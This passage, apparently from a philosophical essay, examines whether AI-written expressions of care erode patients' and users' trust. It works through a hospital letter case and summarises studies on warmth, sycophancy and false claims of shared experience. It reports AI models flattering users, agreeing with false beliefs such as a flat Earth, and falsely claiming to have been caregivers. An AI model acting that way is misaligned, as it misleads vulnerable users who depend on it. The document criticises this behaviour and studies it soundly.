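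Schneier's remedy was for governments to regulate the people and companies that control AI, since regulating the AI itself would repeat the mistake of treating it as a person. He wanted laws requiring companies to disclose when they use AI and how they train it, and penalties large enough to matter. He also wanted those who handle personal data to have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act in a client's interest. Doctors, lawyers and accountants already have such duties because they need unusual access to their clients' lives. He also called for public AI models, built by universities, nonprofits or governments and answerable to the public.

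The doctor is an awkward example for Schneier because a patient can have both kinds of trust in the same person. She may count on the law to punish a disloyal doctor and also believe that this doctor cares what happens to her. She can rightly treat a nurse as someone with intentions, but she would be wrong to attribute the nurse's concern to the hospital's software, as she easily might if the software wrote her a letter with the nurse's name at the bottom.

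### Trust and power

A fiduciary duty requires a powerful party to act loyally but does not reduce its power. In *The Legal Life of Trust*, the legal scholar María Angel endorses a 2019 criticism by Lina Khan and David Pozen. They argued that early attempts to base privacy law on trust made corporate power look legitimate and treated it as a matter between a company and each of its users, which obscured the wider economic arrangements that gave the companies their power.

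Angel also sees a problem with the phrase "trustworthy AI", which policymakers now use widely. Privacy law at least addressed whether a company deserved trust, but the newer phrase applies to the product, so officials audit and benchmark the system and pay less attention to the company that sells it. Vulnerability then comes to mean exposure to technical errors, when it should also include exposure to monopoly and political manipulation. Angel still wants to keep the idea of trust and use it to examine institutions and the larger system they belong to.

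The hospital case partly supports this criticism. A duty of loyalty to each patient might stop a hospital from using her messages against her, but it wouldn't give anyone a say in how a single drafting tool addresses patients at hundreds of institutions. The objection applies less to Schneier than to most defenders of fiduciary duties, because he raised the question of power himself, and public models would at least give hospitals an alternative.

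### O'Neill on well-placed trust

In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill said that the proper aim is trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused", rather than simply more trust, as is commonly assumed. People who lost their savings to the financier Bernard Madoff, she said, had too much trust. In *How to trust intelligently* (2013), she explained that trust is well placed when the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matters concerned. This standard does not include goodwill, so an institution can meet it without caring about anyone.

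Onora O'Neill doesn't think that checks can replace trust. In one of her Reith lectures, which the University of Cambridge has put online, she pointed out that every guarantee is incomplete, and that whoever guards the guardians needs guarding too. If a hospital relied on licences and inspections instead of trust, its patients would still have to trust the inspectors. Checks can also make things worse. In *Onora O'Neill*, an interview with Times Higher Education, she complained that the metrics used to hold universities to account had created perverse incentives. Similarly, a hospital that had to answer every patient's message within a day might meet the target by letting AI send the replies.

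O'Neill's argument supports the first half of premise 1, that institutions depend on trust, but the second half needs rewriting. Trust is good for the person who gives it only when the other party deserves it, unlike air, to which Bok compared it and which is good for everyone who breathes it. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* points out that misplaced trust can be valuable to swindlers. Everyone shares an interest in having institutions that deserve trust and enough good evidence to recognize them. On this version of the premise, simulated care does damage if it makes that evidence worse, even if patients trust their hospitals more than before.

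Some evidence of trustworthiness is harder to fake than kind words. The BBC essay *A Point of View* gives the example of a shop that takes back unwanted goods with no questions asked, a promise that would soon ruin a shop that sold rubbish. The essay also contrasts businesses that handle complaints well with those that send customers to a helpline for a scripted conversation, so people seem to have disliked scripted concern well before software could write it.

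### The hospital case under each view

Hawley and Giddens disagree less than they appear to, because Hawley asked what people need from institutions, while Giddens described how people come to trust them. For example, a patient may trust a hospital more because of a kind letter, even though its error rate would be a better guide.

If institutional trust rests only on rules and track record, the patient needs to know whether the hospital interprets her results correctly and gets urgent cases to a doctor in time. She learns neither from "I know how hard the waiting is," whoever wrote it, so an AI's simulated kindness can't directly damage her grounds for relying on the hospital. She could still have other complaints. Version C, in which an AI writes alone in the nurse's name, gives her a good reason to doubt the hospital's honesty, but she would have just as good a reason if the letter were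 curt.

If trust passes through access points, the nurse matters a great deal. In version A, the patient deals with someone at the hospital who can notice that she is frightened and may remember her next time. Version D, the labeled AI reply, openly removes that contact. The patient may not mind, and the letter may be just as clear, but the hospital has lost a chance to earn her trust. Version C looks like an access point, but there is nobody there. It may reassure her as well as version A does until she finds out, and then she has reason to wonder about every earlier letter. Version B, where the nurse edits and signs a draft, depends on how the nurse handles the draft. The patient has still met someone if the nurse changes a line because she remembers her, but not if the nurse clicks "send" on forty drafts in ten minutes.

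On Bennett's account, the last line of the reply, "Please write again if you are worried," is important. It is a sign of care, but it also makes a commitment on the hospital's behalf, which the hospital can keep even if an AI wrote the line. If the patient writes again and a nurse calls her that afternoon, the hospital has kept that commitment. But if she gets another automatic letter ending with the same invitation, she learns how little the hospital's kind words commit it to.

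## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

In version D of the hospital case, an AI, labeled as such, replies to the frightened patient, so she knows that no nurse wrote "I know how hard the waiting is." She may still wonder whether the system deserves any trust or can only be relied on, like the machine that analyzed her blood. Premise 3, that AI produces signs of care without sincerity or care, implies that she can only rely on it.

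In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) points out that the group wanted people to trust the technology itself as well as the organizations behind it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called its guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" (quoted in Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023, *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*).

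Three imaginary systems help to compare the positions: a pocket calculator, a companion chatbot that tells its user "I care about you," and an adviser chatbot whose developer trained it to act in the user's interest even when the user disapproves. When a user with chest pain asks for reassurance, the adviser tells him to call an ambulance, and he rates the answer one star. Training based only on user ratings would discourage that answer, so the developer must have rewarded something else as well.

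### The argument for mere reliance

Zanotti and colleagues set out the usual argument against trusting AI in three steps:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or keeps moral obligations toward the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore, AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

This means it makes no sense to ask whether AI is trustworthy, just as it makes no sense to ask what color a number is. AI is therefore not untrustworthy in the way a swindler is.

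To defend the first step, Ryan compared three kinds of account of trust. All three require the person who trusts to be vulnerable, to feel confident, and to believe the other party is competent. AI can satisfy these conditions, as when a passenger gets into a self-driving car. Accounts based on goodwill or duty also require a suitable motive and the possibility of betrayal. The third kind treats trust as a prediction from past behavior. AI satisfies this account too, but Ryan argued that it describes only reliance, because it implies that women could trust a sexist employer who behaves well only because he fears legal sanctions.

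*Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) describes trust as the expectation that someone will do the right thing for the right reasons. Suppose you ask your partner, who has never cut anyone's hair, to cut yours. You have no record to rely on, but your partner's good character makes up for that, because you know they would hate to hurt or embarrass you and will therefore be careful.

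*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) states that AI systems, unlike human clinicians, have no goodwill toward us and no motivation to act in our interests. Ryan argued that caring about someone requires being able to feel something about how things turn out for them, and that nothing matters to a system that can't feel. He also discussed Herman Tavani's story in which a self-driving car's robot chauffeur refuses to drive through a red light, even though Tavani's wife needs to get to a hospital. Tavani feels let down, but he admits it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, since its programming left it no choice.

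Dorsch and Deroy used the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between following a rule and following a norm. A creature follows a norm only if it feels moved by it or understands it as a norm. For example, two dogs that meet on neutral ground go through a ritual because their emotions move them to, and a child may decide not to steal because stealing is wrong. Dorsch and Deroy thought AI could neither feel moved by a norm nor understand one, and was more like Jupiter following the laws of physics. They also argued that emotion requires a body that must keep itself in balance to survive.

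Parts of this case are now less convincing. Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and described any emotional reaction from such a system as a pre-programmed response, but nobody writes a modern chatbot's replies in advance. Current chatbots can also explain why a rule would be unfair in a particular case and suggest an exception. That may not amount to understanding a norm, but Jupiter can't do it, so the comparison no longer settles the matter. The claim about bodies depends on a disputed theory of emotion, and Dorsch and Deroy accepted that a system without a metabolism could in theory perform the same functions.

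The argument still clearly implies that we can only rely on the calculator. It also explains what is wrong with the companion chatbot, which says "I care about you" when, according to the argument, it has no such motive. The adviser is harder to classify. It behaves as if the user's dependence were a reason to act, which is what Karen Jones's later account requires of trustworthy people, provided their deeper motive is not something like indifference. The dispute is over whether there is only indifference behind the adviser's behavior.

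In Ryan's view, eBay's users rely on its website and algorithms, but they can trust the company and the people who work there. He worried that calling the technology trustworthy would let companies escape responsibility for it. For example, a carmaker could blame a crash on its car's independent decisions.

### Whether reliability is enough

Dorsch and Deroy examined whether we lose anything by settling for reliability if AI can't be trustworthy. They tested this on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. The tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a risk score. If the score is above a certain threshold, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise, a human screener decides. The screener needs to know when the score is wrong. For instance, scores tend to rise as reports accumulate, even when the reports come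 from parents in a custody battle who keep accusing each other.

Giving an AI tool feelings wouldn't help someone who uses it to predict abuse. If the tool reported that fear had led it to score a case 15 out of 20, the user would have to work out why it was afraid. A tool with a perfect conscience might still be bad at predicting abuse. Dorsch and Deroy therefore recommended telling users how accurate the system is, and calling it "trustworthy" only when the word means more than "reliable".

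This works well for the calculator, and for the half of the hospital's letter that explains a test result. But Dorsch and Deroy limited their argument to systems trained on data with known correct answers, and no such data can establish the one correct thing to say to a frightened patient. Chatbots also constantly face new requests, which puts their users in the position of the person getting the haircut, where Dorsch and Deroy thought trust was most useful. Reliability may therefore be enough for the screening tool but not for the companion chatbot or the adviser.

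The philosopher Nicholas Carroll considered what would happen if developers could build AI with goodwill. His paper in Philosophy & Technology, *Artificial Goodwill and Human Vulnerability*, argues that they shouldn't. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the paper, Carroll distinguishes three things that goodwill might mean:

- An absence of ill will, in a system that could have acted on ill will.
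- Friendly feelings toward the person.
- A disposition to treat the fact that someone is counting on the system as a compelling reason to act.

The calculator lacks goodwill in even the least demanding of the three senses, because it bears no ill will only because it is incapable of it. Carroll thinks that no current AI has goodwill in any of these senses, but that future AI might.

Carroll objects that goodwill sometimes fails. He imagines an artificial nanny that is fond of the child in its care. Even a very stable fondness might fail one day, and the nanny would then betray the family. A merely reliable nanny could malfunction and cause an accident, like a bookshelf that collapses, but it could not betray them. Since we can choose what to build, Carroll recommends the merely reliable kind.

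This proposal may give up too much. A child who wanders into the road is in the same danger whether the nanny has betrayed her or malfunctioned, so the choice should depend partly on which nanny would let it happen less often. Baier valued trust because it lets the trusted person use discretion in situations that instructions don't cover. A nanny that cares about the child might notice a danger its designers didn't think of. *Trust as a Solution to Human Vulnerability* similarly argues that trusting care robots can reduce people's vulnerability because it gives them new options and lets them delegate responsibility.

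A developer could also follow Carroll's recommendation by building no goodwill into a companion chatbot, but still have it say "I care about you." The user would feel betrayed when it failed her, although on Carroll's view it could only malfunction, not betray her. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes such systems as designed to elicit trust and "speak in the grammar of care". It warns of pathogenic vulnerability, meaning vulnerability that an attempt to help creates or makes worse. For example, a companion chatbot meant to relieve loneliness might leave its user more isolated. To avoid the risk that users feel betrayed, developers would also have to make the system sound merely reliable.

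### Obligations that come from a function

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) rejected the first step of the argument for mere reliance. They thought accounts of trustworthiness based on goodwill or character were too centered on humans, since people can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy without thinking it has a will. On their account, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. A machine can have obligations because it has a function, just as a heart ought to beat at a certain rate because its function is to pump blood.

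An artifact can get its function from its designer's intentions or from its history. Knives, for instance, have the function of cutting partly because earlier knives benefited people by cutting well, which helps explain why knives still exist. The two kinds of function can conflict when the design is bad. A cancer-detecting AI whose design left it unable to recognize ordinary tumors would work exactly as designed, but it wouldn't be trustworthy, since cancer-detecting AI exists today partly because such systems recognize tumors. In such conflicts, Simion and Kelp gave priority to the function that comes from history.

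In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) answered objections from several philosophers. One of them, Dong-yong Choi, had argued that having a function doesn't oblige a system to fulfill it. Kelp and Simion agreed, using the example of a satellite navigation device that nobody installs in a car. The device never guides anyone, but it breaks no obligation, because it only has to guide drivers when it is working normally in normal conditions.

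Fei Song objected that Kelp and Simion's account implies an AI can betray people. Kelp and Simion did not find this absurd. They thought we are betrayed, rather than just disappointed, when we were entitled to expect something and didn't merely predict it, and that a machine's function can entitle us to expect things of it. They also doubted that trust requires any risk of betrayal, since the motto "In God we trust" makes sense to believers who think God could never betray them.

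Rune Nyrup and another critic raised what is probably the most serious objection to Kelp and Simion's account. The function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching. If it does this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, the account seems to make it perfectly trustworthy. Kelp and Simion replied that it is trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories, because that isn't part of its function. They compared it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss has ordered, which counts toward his being a trustworthy gang member. In their view, there may be moral reasons to change the system or stop using it, but those reasons don't affect how trustworthy it is.

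The reply is consistent, but it leaves out what a frightened patient wants to know. The gang member is trustworthy from the boss's point of view, but that doesn't reassure his victim. Likewise, if companion chatbots survive because they keep lonely people subscribed, one that says "I care about you" at the right moment may be doing its job perfectly. On Baier's account, the test is whether the system is concerned for the person who depends on it, which is closer to the user's own question.

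The calculator is fully trustworthy on this account if it adds correctly. The adviser rates well if its function is to serve the user's interest. But if its developer keeps later versions on the market only because users enjoy talking to them, that history might give the adviser the function of pleasing people, which would override the original design. To judge the adviser, we would have to know both what its developer first intended and why the developer keeps it in service.

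### Trust without an agent

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen proposed an account of trust under which people can trust a rope. According to the Prindle Institute (2024), a climber who trusts her rope relies on it without questioning it, but doesn't credit it with good intentions. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, explained that on Nguyen's account, trust is a disposition both to accept that something will do its job and to dismiss doubts about it. Kant's neighbors would therefore trust him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear on time.

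The account describes the calculator well, since hardly anyone checks its sums. It could also apply to chatbots, but the Prindle Institute noted that people stop questioning a tool partly because it is predictable. A chatbot is less predictable than an alarm clock, for example, because it may answer the same question differently from one day to the next. Someone who used the companion chatbot without questioning it would trust it in Nguyen's sense, but that trust might be unwise. An unquestioning user of the adviser could at least benefit from its unwelcome advice, provided he had good evidence that it gave such advice consistently.

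The other side also has a climbing example. On Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Giubilini discussed Richard Holton's case of a climber who can either use a rope or take a friend's hand. Even if both are equally reliable, the climber has additional reasons to take the hand. Nguyen's account explains how people depend on a rope without thinking about it, but not what is special about the hand.

Viehoff compared accounts of trust that require the trusted thing to be an agent with accounts that don't. He asked how well each kind distinguishes trust from reliance, explains cooperation and distrust, and makes sense of betrayal, and found that neither was clearly better. Accounts that require an agent can explain cooperation partly by the fact that people often try harder when they notice that others are counting on them. But someone who stops checking a phone or a colleague also has more attention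 for other things, which Nguyen's account explains without requiring an agent. On betrayal, Viehoff pointed out that a violinist whose bow breaks during a concert feels more than disappointment, though perhaps less than betrayal.

Viehoff concluded that either the broad or the narrow concept of trust would do if everyone understood which one they were using. The danger is that people will call machines trustworthy in the broad sense but keep the expectations that go with the narrow one. A patient might hear that the hospital's AI is trustworthy and conclude that it is on her side. Viehoff suspected that critics exaggerate this danger, and cited research in which people who thought trust applied to AI were no more likely than others to hold it fully responsible for its actions. He also pointed out that if it makes no sense to trust a machine, distrusting one makes no sense either, so we can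 only decline to rely on it. He thought people needed the stronger language of distrust for technology that large companies more or less force on them.

Distrusting the company would often serve the same purpose and would keep responsibility where Ryan wanted it. But a patient who gets an odd letter may not know which company supplied the software, and she can distrust the letter before she finds out.

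Zanotti and colleagues proposed two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI, with a shared core. *Trust in Medical AI*, which concerns phone apps for diabetes, describes this core as a basis of reliance, adherence to ethical principles, and a risk that leaves someone vulnerable. Zanotti and colleagues wanted the AI version to cover the values built into a system's design and use. The calculator involves few such values. The adviser's developer chose to put the user's interest above approval, and with this version of trust, people could credit the developer for that choice. They could also criticize the companion chatbot's false intimacy as a design fault without first deciding whether the chatbot has a mind.

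There is no agreement on how much people need to know about a system's inner workings to trust it. Durán and Pozzi (2025) ask what makes an AI trustworthy and whether it comes down to examining the algorithm's patterns. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) argues that people can appropriately trust an AI nobody can explain if it has a good enough record. A record of correct diagnoses can support that kind of trust in a diagnostic system, but it is little evidence of concern, because a system without concern could build up the same record.

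### Whether AI care is only simulated

A chatbot could simulate care in more than one way. It might have only a learned habit of producing caring words. Or it might have internal states that make it give weight to the user's good, much as concern does in a person, but feel nothing. Ryan allowed that AI might act as people do without being moved by anything, so we may learn little about whether a system feels from how it behaves.

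In August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly because the models had shown apparent distress in tests. The company said it was highly uncertain about their moral status. In April 2026 its researchers reported that a Claude model had internal representations of emotions such as desperation that influenced its behavior, including how often it flattered users. The researchers called these representations functional emotions and said they did not imply that the model felt anything.

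If a state like this shapes what a chatbot does, its emotional language is more than words. The state could still be a poor substitute for goodwill. A state that resembles affection might lead a system to flatter someone who needs a warning, as affection sometimes does in people. To count as concern, it would have to make the system respond to what is good for the user, and keep doing so when circumstances change.

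Nobody knows whether any AI system feels concern. A chatbot's statements are weak evidence either way, because developers train models on human descriptions of feelings and can train them to claim or deny having any. It is also unclear whether goodwill requires feeling. Baier allowed goodwill to be minimal. A nurse who feels nothing at the end of a long shift may still go back to check on a patient because she wants him to recover. If such a want can exist without feeling, the AI adviser might have a little goodwill, but otherwise it may do everything a caring person would do and still have none.

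Premise 3 can still hold in a weaker form despite this uncertainty. The argument depends on AI's kind words being poor evidence of concern, which they can be even if some systems have a little concern. A developer can train a chatbot to say "I care about you" without training it to do anything for the user, so the companion chatbot and the adviser might end a conversation with the same sentence. The user could tell them apart only when what was good for him conflicted with what he would approve of, as happened with the chest pain, and most conversations contain no such conflict.

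## How signs of care win trust that is not deserved

A chatbot's kind words are weak evidence of concern, but they still affect trust because, according to premise 2, people judge trustworthiness partly by signs of care. This habit mostly serves them well with other people but causes problems when they apply it to a machine.

### Compassion and guilt

In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Joseph Masotti imagines a driver whose car has broken down on a deserted road with no phone signal. One stranger walks up with a warm smile and asks in a concerned voice how he can help. Another makes the same offer in a monotone, with a blank face. Most drivers would trust the first stranger more, though they know nothing about either man's skill with engines. Masotti thinks this is reasonable because compassion includes a wish to relieve suffering, so a person who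 feels it will probably try harder to help.

Guilt works in a similar way after someone has done wrong. If a friend who gossiped about you promises in a flat voice never to do it again, you will probably doubt her, because she doesn't seem to feel bad. Masotti cites a 2006 study by Hareli and Eisikovits, who found that apologies led to forgiveness when they conveyed guilt. But guilt is narrower evidence than compassion. A friend who is sorry about the gossip may stop gossiping, but her apology is no reason to trust her with unrelated things, such as looking after your dog.

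Some people fake both emotions. Masotti calls them emotional manipulators, and he thinks the habit of trusting emotional signs survives only because such people are rare.

Chatbots can easily show compassion and guilt. In one of Masotti's examples, a man named Alan tells a chatbot called FriendGPT about his mental health. It answers, "It hurts me to hear how tough things have been", its animated face smiles reassuringly, and Alan comes to trust it to support him. In another, a digital companion called Sandra offends a user, Jason, then says she feels horrible and lowers her head. Jason forgives her and expects her to do better. Masotti argues that either response would be fair evidence of trustworthiness in a person but is no evidence at all in most current AI systems. He calls this mismatch the Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap.

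Signs of care win undeserved trust because people treat machines socially without meaning to. Masotti cites Nass and Moon's finding that people were overly polite when they gave a computer feedback on its performance, even if they denied that computers have feelings.

Masotti argues that even if FriendGPT supported Alan reliably for years, its display of compassion gave him no reason to expect this, so he would have been right by luck. This seems to be the strongest part of the argument, because it doesn't depend on whether the system feels anything. Masotti's broader claim, that most current systems fail every major account of trustworthiness, is easier to dispute. He describes companion chatbots as machines built to maximize subscriptions, which may be true of many of them. It is less true of the adviser chatbot in the previous section, whose developer trained it to give advice that users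 dislike.

### What a kind sentence is worth

A sign of care can be good evidence when it comes from people and lose its value when machines produce it. Suppose a hospital has 200 nurses, and half of them care about the patients who write to them. Each nurse writes one letter. Of the caring nurses, 90% include a kind sentence, and the rest are too rushed. Of the uncaring nurses, 30% include one, out of habit or because a manager might read the letter. Patients therefore receive 90 kind letters from nurses who care and 30 from nurses who don't. The chance that a kind letter comes from a caring nurse is 90 in 120, or 75%, up from 50% before the patient opened it.

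Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

chance of care, given a kind sentence = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 75%

In version B of the hospital case, the hospital adopts a drafting tool, and uncaring nurses start sending kind letters as often as caring nurses do. Patients receive 90 kind letters from each group, so the chance that a nurse cares is 50% both before and after a patient reads a kind letter from her. The table also includes a case halfway between this one and the one without the tool.

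| Uncaring nurses who write a kind sentence | Chance that the nurse cares, if the letter is kind | Chance that the nurse cares, if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

The caring nurses write the same sentences in all of these cases and mean them just as much, but the sentences no longer distinguish them from their colleagues. Writing more warmly wouldn't help, because the tool can match whatever they write. Patients also lose a warning, since a curt letter used to be strong evidence that the nurse didn't care, and in the last row it is no evidence either way.

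Version C, in which an AI writes alone in a nurse's name, has a similar effect even if no nurse uses the tool. Suppose the 200 nurses write as they did at first, and the hospital adds 100 letters from a system that has no concern for anyone and always includes a kind sentence. Then 90 of the 220 kind letters, or 41%, come from someone who cares. If a patient could tell which letters came from the machine and set them aside, 75% of the remaining kind letters would come from someone who cares.

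After the hospital adopts the drafting tool, a patient who keeps her old rule will be 75% confident that a kind letter comes from a nurse who cares, when she should be 50% confident. She will trust 90 uncaring nurses, up from 30. If she drops the rule, she avoids that mistake but also stops believing the 90 nurses who care. These are the two outcomes in premise 4, and the arithmetic alone can't show how many people end up in each.

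Masotti considers a way to make signs of care reliable again. Developers could build systems whose displays of emotion always match what they go on to do, and guarantee this to users. If FriendGPT said it would be there for Alan, it would be. One obstacle is that people in different cultures expect different things from the same display. Masotti says that enthusiasm may make American users trust a system more, while Japanese users don't take it as a sign of trustworthiness. Another obstacle is that a company can shut down or alter its chatbot whenever it likes. Users of the companion app Replika reported great distress when its owner removed some features.

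### How much tone affects trust

The arithmetic matters only if people respond to the signs. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 115 people, most of them young, who each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show low, medium or high levels of warmth and, separately, of competence. Participants rated their trust, in a looser sense than Baier's, on a seven-point scale.

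Competence had the largest effect on trust, which was 2.3 points higher when the chatbot showed high competence than when it showed low competence. Going from low to high warmth added 0.6 points, nearly all of it between low and medium. Warmth had a much larger effect on how human the chatbot seemed, which competence did not significantly affect.

The other participants met a chatbot that varied in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone feels, and affective empathy means sharing the feeling. Showing more cognitive empathy raised trust by about half a point, while showing more affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but had no detectable effect on trust. FriendGPT's claim that Alan's troubles hurt it expresses affective empathy, so the sentence Masotti chose may be less effective than he thought.

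Premise 2 is only that people rely partly on signs of care when deciding whether to trust, and these results support it. They also suggest that signs of care have a small effect when competence varies a lot. But a chatbot told to be incompetent is a much worse adviser than anything a hospital would install. If patients mostly use systems that seem competent, tone may explain more of the difference in how much patients trust them.

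Too much closeness can put people off. Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026), in *COMPANIONSIM*, used an AI model to generate 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot showed one companionable behavior, such as validating the user's feelings, claiming emotions or using endearments. In the first study, 628 Americans rated the chatbots, and in the second, 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria did. Both groups liked the companionable chatbots less than plain ones and were less willing to rely on them for information. The larger group also reported less affective trust, a willingness to be vulnerable that is closer to what Baier means by trust.

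The differences were small. The largest was 0.13, on the scale for relying on the chatbot, and it fell to 0.04 in the second study. Some of the strongest reactions were to chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user, for instance by calling the user "my darling", which a hospital letter is unlikely to do. The raters were also reading other people's conversations. As Anthis and colleagues acknowledge, a stranger may find a sentence insincere when the person it was written for finds it comforting. Together with the live experiment, the results suggest that moderate warmth wins some trust, more warmth adds little, and intimacy may lose some.

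### Warmth and wrong answers

Warmth would be worse than uninformative if the warmer of two systems tended to be the less reliable one, because it would lead people to trust the wrong system. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found this pattern in an experiment reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, April 2026).

The researchers defined a model's warmth as "the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent". This is close to what "signs of care" means in the hospital case. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o itself. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded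 warmer than the originals.

Both versions of each model then answered questions with checkable answers. The questions came from four standard tests, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by these amounts:

| Test | Rise in error rate |
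|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 percentage points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 percentage points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 percentage points |

On average, the chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.43 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60% over the original models. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above that average.

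The researchers also added a sentence about the user's feelings or situation to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 percentage points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points.

In another variation, where users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. When users also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. In one example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one says it is sorry he feels down and tells him he is right.

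Any further training might damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Since the cold models had nearly the same training apart from style, the warm models' extra errors probably come from the warmth. Warm replies were also shorter, but after adjusting for length, the error rate was still 6.99 points higher. On tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model scored lower on one test. Warmth training therefore seems to affect how a model uses its knowledge in conversation more than how much it knows.

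Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn this from people, who often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings. If so, the problem is probably avoidable, because people can also be kind and accurate at once, as a good oncology nurse is. The researchers propose training models on examples that are both. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm has the same effect, and it was smaller and less consistent when they instructed three models to be warm instead of training them to be. All five models in the study date from 2024, and a company with more elaborate training methods might do better.

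For these models, though, a warmer tone was a sign of a less accurate answer, especially when the user was sad. The researchers did not test frightened users, like the patient in the hospital case. Still, a patient who writes in distress may get a reply that training has made both kinder in tone and less accurate.

### Agreement that feels like support

Taking someone's side is also a sign of care. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's community had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong. On average, the models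 told 51% of them that they were not.

To measure how sycophancy affects users, the researchers had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight rounds. Some talked to a version adjusted to be sycophantic, and others to one that was not. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. On seven-point scales, the people who talked to it rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

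A second experiment, with 804 people reading about imaginary conflicts, gave similar results. The effects held whether the chatbot sounded human or machine-like, so agreement can win trust without a friendly manner. The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or how that person might see it.

Both experiments measured what people said they would do, and someone who says she won't apologize may later do so. Some users of the sycophantic chatbot may also have been in the right, but they had no good way to tell from the conversation alone whether it agreed with them because of the facts or because it agreed with nearly everyone. By the earlier arithmetic, "you did nothing wrong" is informative when it comes from an adviser who would have said something else if you had done something wrong.

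Cheng and colleagues point out that users prefer the agreeable model, so its developer has little commercial reason to change it, and training on users' ratings can make later models even more agreeable. This training also makes kind words from AI likely to be worse evidence of care than kind words from uncaring people. An uncaring nurse uses whatever phrases she has picked up, while training that rewards approval selects the phrases that work best on readers.

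### Claims of shared experience

Someone who has been through the same thing can offer more specific reassurance, and relatives who look after people with dementia often seek it from each other in online communities. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (Goel, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 replies from two such communities with replies from three AI models instructed to respond like a peer.

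The human replies drew constantly on the writers' own lives. One person described learning to ask a care home about staffing and medication before moving her father there. Another had felt guilty about choosing such a home until she saw that needing help was not a failure. Stories like these show that the writer understands and knows what she is talking about, so they support trust in both her goodwill and her competence.

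The AI models mostly offered comfort and general advice. But Llama, the most peer-like of the three, sometimes wrote "I've been in similar situations" or "I've been there too". GPT-4o-mini usually avoided such claims and wrote that many caregivers share these feelings. MedGemma, a medical model, was the most restrained and mainly restated what the caregiver had written. All three had instructions to act as peers, so developers evidently have some choice about whether a supportive chatbot claims experiences it never had.

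Some replies were harder to classify. For example, "Many caregivers have shared with me" suggests that caregivers have confided in the system, though it doesn't claim that the system ever looked after anyone. Goel and colleagues recommend that a system comfort people without claiming any experience, say where its knowledge of caregivers comes from, and direct users to real peers when they need someone who has been a caregiver.

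From a person, "I've been there" is usually better evidence than a kind tone. Most people without the experience wouldn't say it, and a few questions about medication or night-time wandering could expose someone who lied. A chatbot can answer those questions with made-up details. Its claim is also false, whereas a warm tone is neither true nor false. The hospital letter's "I know how hard the waiting is" is a milder version of the same claim. A nurse who once waited for a biopsy result could write it truthfully.

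The study shows that models can make false claims of experience when told to act as peers, but not that these claims win anyone's trust. The researchers did not ask caregivers how they reacted to the claims, and some caregivers may recognize them as false at once.

### How far the trust can be exploited

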